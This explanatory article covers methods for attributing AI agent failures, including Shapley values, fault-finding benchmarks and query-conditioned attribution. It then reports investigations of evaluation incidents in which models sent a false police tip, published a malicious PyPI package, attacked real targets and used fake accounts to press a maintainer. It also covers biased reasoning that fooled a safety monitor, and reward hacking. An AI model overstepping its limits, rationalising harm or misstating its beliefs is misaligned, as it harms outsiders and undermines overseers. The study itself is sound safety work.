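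In an invented example, an invoice agent is instructed to pay verified suppliers without asking for approval, and its tool result comes from the wrong lookup.

| In the context | Probability of paying the fake invoice |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Only the instruction | 0.05 |
| Only the wrong lookup | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.60 |

Removing the instruction cuts the probability from 0.60 to 0.05, a drop of 0.55, and removing the lookup does the same. The two drops add up to 1.10, which is more than the 0.60 to be explained. Adding each cause alone to an empty context explains too little, since each contributes 0.05 and the remaining 0.50 can't be attributed to either one alone.

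Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total so that the shares do add up. They average the effect of adding a cause over every order in which the causes could arrive. The instruction contributes 0.05 if it comes first and 0.55 if it comes after the lookup:

$$\phi_{\text{instruction}} = \tfrac12(0.05 - 0) + \tfrac12(0.60 - 0.05) = 0.30$$

The lookup also gets 0.30. That may be a fair way to divide responsibility between whoever wrote the prompt and whoever runs the database, but it doesn't predict the effect of a repair, since fixing the lookup would lower the risk by 0.55. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of candidate causes, and 30 causes have over a billion combinations.

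None of the 0.60 went to the model, because the calculation kept the weights fixed. To give the model a share, one has to treat it as a third cause and choose a replacement for it. If the replacement is a cautious model that doesn't pay the invoice in any of the four cases, the original model's share is about 0.22 and the other two causes get about 0.19 each. If the replacement behaves exactly like the original, the original's share is zero and the other two get 0.30 each, as before. Both calculations are correct, so whether the model is to blame depends on which other model one thinks the company should have used.

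### Tests of fault-finding

Since 2025, researchers have built benchmarks to measure how well software can find the step where a run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) uses failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

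Deng and colleagues apply nearly the same definition to memory. They added recording code to four systems, ranging from a model that keeps the whole history in its context to dedicated memory software. The code records each operation, such as "extract facts" or "update entry", along with its input and output, and links the operations into a graph. The researchers then marked the faulty operation and the type of error in 160 failures by hand.

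MemTrace is an automatic investigator, a language model that starts from the messages most relevant to the question and its correct answer. It checks the operations that used those messages and, if they worked correctly, follows the information to the next operations. A variant removes the links between them and has the model search the list of operations by keyword. The results below use GPT-5.4 as the investigator.

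| Method | Faulty operation found | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole log at once | 18.8% | 1.17 million |
| Following the graph | 38.1% | 1.88 million |
| Searching the operations | 46.3% | 0.30 million |

The search variant found 87.5% of the faults in a plain retrieval system but 35% in EverMemOS, one of the dedicated memory programs. With GPT-4.1 mini as the investigator, no method got above 15% overall. Still, when Deng and colleagues used the partly correct diagnoses to rewrite the memory systems' prompts automatically, performance rose by up to 7.62 percentage points.

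Deng and colleagues call an operation decisive if the system would have succeeded with that operation's output corrected and every later operation working perfectly. They don't rerun the system this way, because it would cost too much and the later operations might fail anyway. The definition picks out a single operation. In the invoice example, correcting either cause would nearly always have prevented the payment, so if both count as faults, the definition selects the earlier one. Deng and colleagues leave cases with several independent faults to later work.

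An action can also need explaining when nothing has failed. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian and colleagues, 2026) ranks the parts of an agent's history by how much they contributed to a given action. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) object in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* that one ranking per action isn't enough. When an airline's agent cancels a booking, the decision to cancel may rest on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the booking number comes from the customer's first message. The relevant source depends on what the auditor wants to know, so their method takes the auditor's question as an input.

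It works without access to the agent's own model. A small open model of two or three billion parameters reads the record, followed by a choice between the real action and an alternative that leaves out the part in question, such as proceeding without that booking number. One backward pass gives the sensitivity $a_i$ of this choice to every token $i$ in the history. The method then raises the score of tokens whose meaning is close to the question:

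$$w_i = a_i\, e^{R_i/\tau}$$

$R_i$ measures the closeness, and $\tau$ sets how much it counts. Adding up the scores within each step gives the ranking. This takes three passes through the small model. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the two ablation methods for retrieved text took more passes, 64 for ContextCite and about 41 for leave-one-out.

Liu and colleagues' benchmark has 1,396 questions about recorded runs, each with one correct source. With a small Granite model, the method ranked the correct source first 57% of the time, against 38% for ContextCite. With a small Qwen model, it did so only 38% of the time, and leave-one-out did better at 45%. The full system combines three small models and calls a larger one when they disagree. It found the correct source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model in their comparison, which read the whole record.

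Even the best system is wrong about one time in three on questions with a single right answer. Liu and colleagues also say they trace an action's basis in the visible record, which is different from its cause in the model's computation. An auditor can learn that the policy in step 1 covered the cancellation, but the model may have cancelled for some other reason, just as it can cite a passage it didn't use.

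### When the instructions left a gap

In real incidents, no one has labelled the cause in advance. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported a set of cases in which Claude had done unintended things on outside websites, mostly by persisting with a task it couldn't finish as given. The case that drew the most attention was a false tip about an unsolved homicide, which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July.

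According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out steps such as logging in or sharing personal information but did not forbid submitting forms. Anthropic reads the transcript as showing that Claude was making up sample content, not trying to deceive anyone, but says its view might change with further analysis. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* adds that the instructions also banned creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, which a more careful model might have taken to include a false witness statement.

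The tip would probably not have been sent if the agent had been forbidden to submit forms, if it had been given a copy of the website instead of the real one, or if the model had refused to invent a witness. As in the invoice example, removing any one cause removes most of the effect, so no single one can be called "the" cause. Anthropic changed the environment and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which works whatever the explanation turns out to be.

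Other cases in the report have simpler explanations. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. In another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page.

### An explanation that didn't last

Anthropic had found more serious incidents in the summer. In cybersecurity exercises, Claude had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional company's network. Its prompt stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents, involving Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software,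 and 15 outside systems installed it. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target.

The first search for incidents, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth case from January, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. That search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

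In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude kept calling the internet a simulation in its written reasoning, so it seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now saw two faults in the models, recklessness and biased reasoning that favours whatever justifies carrying on.

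A set of comparisons changed that view. The researchers separately showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the PyPI run and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real, while the model's reasoning during the run had clearly labelled only about 1% as real. The same weights could therefore recognise the evidence, but something in the long context kept the model from doing so.

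### Editing the transcript

Anthropic's main experimental tool was resampling. The researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed some of the text, let the model continue many times and counted how often it took the harmful action. This is the context ablation described in the last section, applied to a long transcript.

Investigators added evidence that the target system was real just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had acted because it mistook the internet for a simulation, this doubt should have made it stop more often. It abandoned the original plan in every replay only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked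 for a simulated way to do the same thing 22% of the time.

None of the prompts had specified which systems the model was allowed to touch, so the researchers also tested a reminder to touch only those named in the task. When the reminder came last in the context, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays. When three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. An instruction's effect can therefore depend on how long ago the model read it, and testing the reminder in only one position would have been misleading.

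The same technique pointed to a different cause for Opus 4.7. The model had acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. In replays, it continued to engage the real site about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was years old made no difference. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and a stronger note in the user's turn cut it to zero. Opus 4.7's mistake was about permission, and clearer instructions might have prevented it.

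The internal research model seemed the best behaved of the three because it recognised a real company and stopped. When the researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time, so the good outcome had largely been luck. It never stopped when they swapped in a fictional company's name, so the evidence of a real company did matter. When they began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real, it stopped every time. A neutral opening sentence raised the rate to 14%, so interrupting the model had some effect of its own.

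The environment contributed too. The research model's assigned target had shut down partway through the run, so it couldn't complete the task. In replays that offered a way to end the task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering the shutdown. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit when its target became unreachable, but a fault in the harness made the command fail. It tried seven more times before its run ended.

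The researchers also gave the transcripts to other models, which is the replacement needed in the invoice example. No model was consistently the safe one to compare against. From the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always did. That comparison makes the model's share of the cause look large. But on the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did about 85% of the time.

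Anthropic notes that the replays begin after the agent has already taken many steps, some of them harmful, and a model may continue the behavior it finds there. A Claude model also invented the later tool results, which may differ from what the real systems would have returned.

### What the model and its activations revealed

Investigators can also pause a transcript and ask the model whether its actions might affect real people. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was near zero. It rose to about 40% after the harness condensed the context for the second time, although condensing adds no new evidence. The model also admitted possible harm in 27% of answers, up from 13%, when the question came as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. Its answers therefore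 depended on the question's wording and the state of the context as well as on whatever it had registered about its situation.

Anthropic then examined the activations with natural language autoencoders and a simpler tool called the template lens, or T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, the T-lens detected words of doubt such as "probably" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. The autoencoder descriptions presented the environment as real for 44 of the 234 actions where the reasoning mentioned a simulation.

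This fits the idea that the model held doubts it didn't write down, but it is weak evidence. Autoencoders invent details, and the 19% would be more informative if compared with the rate for a run that really was simulated, where any such signal would be false. Descriptions of the model "building a justification for continuing" appeared in 4% of its follow-up answers. Anthropic notes that these descriptions may just summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

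Signs of rationalisation appeared in 10 of 210 answers where the research model said it wouldn't attack a real target and then carried on. The researchers found no reliable sign of it in the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, which makes the result for this model a little stronger.

Overall, interpretability gave hints that agreed with the other methods but settled nothing by itself. Anthropic says it trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience reading them, and is less sure how to interpret replays and activations. This ranking is uncomfortable because the written reasoning had led the company to the wrong conclusion in July. The reasoning also misled a software monitor meant to catch reckless behaviour, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about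 50% when it saw only the actions and their results.

### Looking for the cause in training

If a model's own habits contributed, investigators next examine the training that produced them. Anthropic scanned records of reinforcement learning and found mild forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2 to 4% of training episodes, depending on the model. An example is arguing that a forbidden shortcut is fine because the tests won't check for it. The rate didn't rise as training went on, which suggests training wasn't consistently rewarding such reasoning.

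In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website was only a mock-up. Many of these episodes were computer tasks whose intended solution was broken. The model was right about the mock-up each time. Anthropic suspects that a model trained mostly in simulations may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

The best evidence about training comes from two versions of Mythos 5 that Anthropic trained. One version's training included a few early tasks that were impossible to complete and rewarded the model for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, trained without those tasks, which its staff found more usable. The versions also differed in how training treated unnecessary questions to the user, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the impossible tasks.

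A later experiment came closer. The researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through its training and continued training it with a broader set of such tasks. A model then graded biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. The median score was 6 at the midpoint, 4 for the released Mythos 5 and 2 for the copy with the extra tasks. Anthropic concluded that leaving the tasks out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The experiment shows that such training reduces biased reasoning but not where the bias came from, and the company reports no single root cause.

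Anthropic suspects that reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, explains much of the difference between models on related tests. In a simplified simulation of an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, no released model carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to hack rewards carried it out in 38% of runs. So reward hacking can lead to this kind of behaviour, but it is still a guess whether it did so in Mythos 5.

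### The UK test, examined twice

In another case, two organisations investigated the same behaviour. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and found that in 10 runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed.

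Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that this time the internet connection was deliberate, and nobody had told the models to stay off it. In August AISI didn't yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real. AISI (2026) later said it had studied the model's alignment as one contributing cause, alongside its own work on secure test environments.

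In October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reported on simulated replications of the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Instead of replaying the long run, they gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Then they either let it continue or asked whether continuing would do harm. They edited the summary several times to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate didn't fall. Mythos 5 often agreed that the attack would be harmful and still attacked when left to continue.

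The model also wrongly argued that real targets were simulated, but never that simulated targets were real. A model that was merely confused should sometimes have made both errors. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models, though Mythos 5's were the most pronounced.

These results differ from those of Anthropic's September experiment, in which a plain statement that the host was real did end the original plan. The incidents, wording and starting points were all different, and any of these could explain the discrepancy.

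In its own study of the UK test, Anthropic replayed the transcript from a particular point. Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13%, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when Mythos 5 started from the beginning of the challenge, it took unsanctioned actions of any kind in 9 of 43 runs (21%). So the steps before the chosen point had already made the attack much more likely, and a replay that starts there can't show which steps had that effect.

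XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated. Anthropic's September replications can't settle the dispute. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of simulated runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But whenever one of the newer models did so, it had correctly stated in its reasoning that the environment was simulated.
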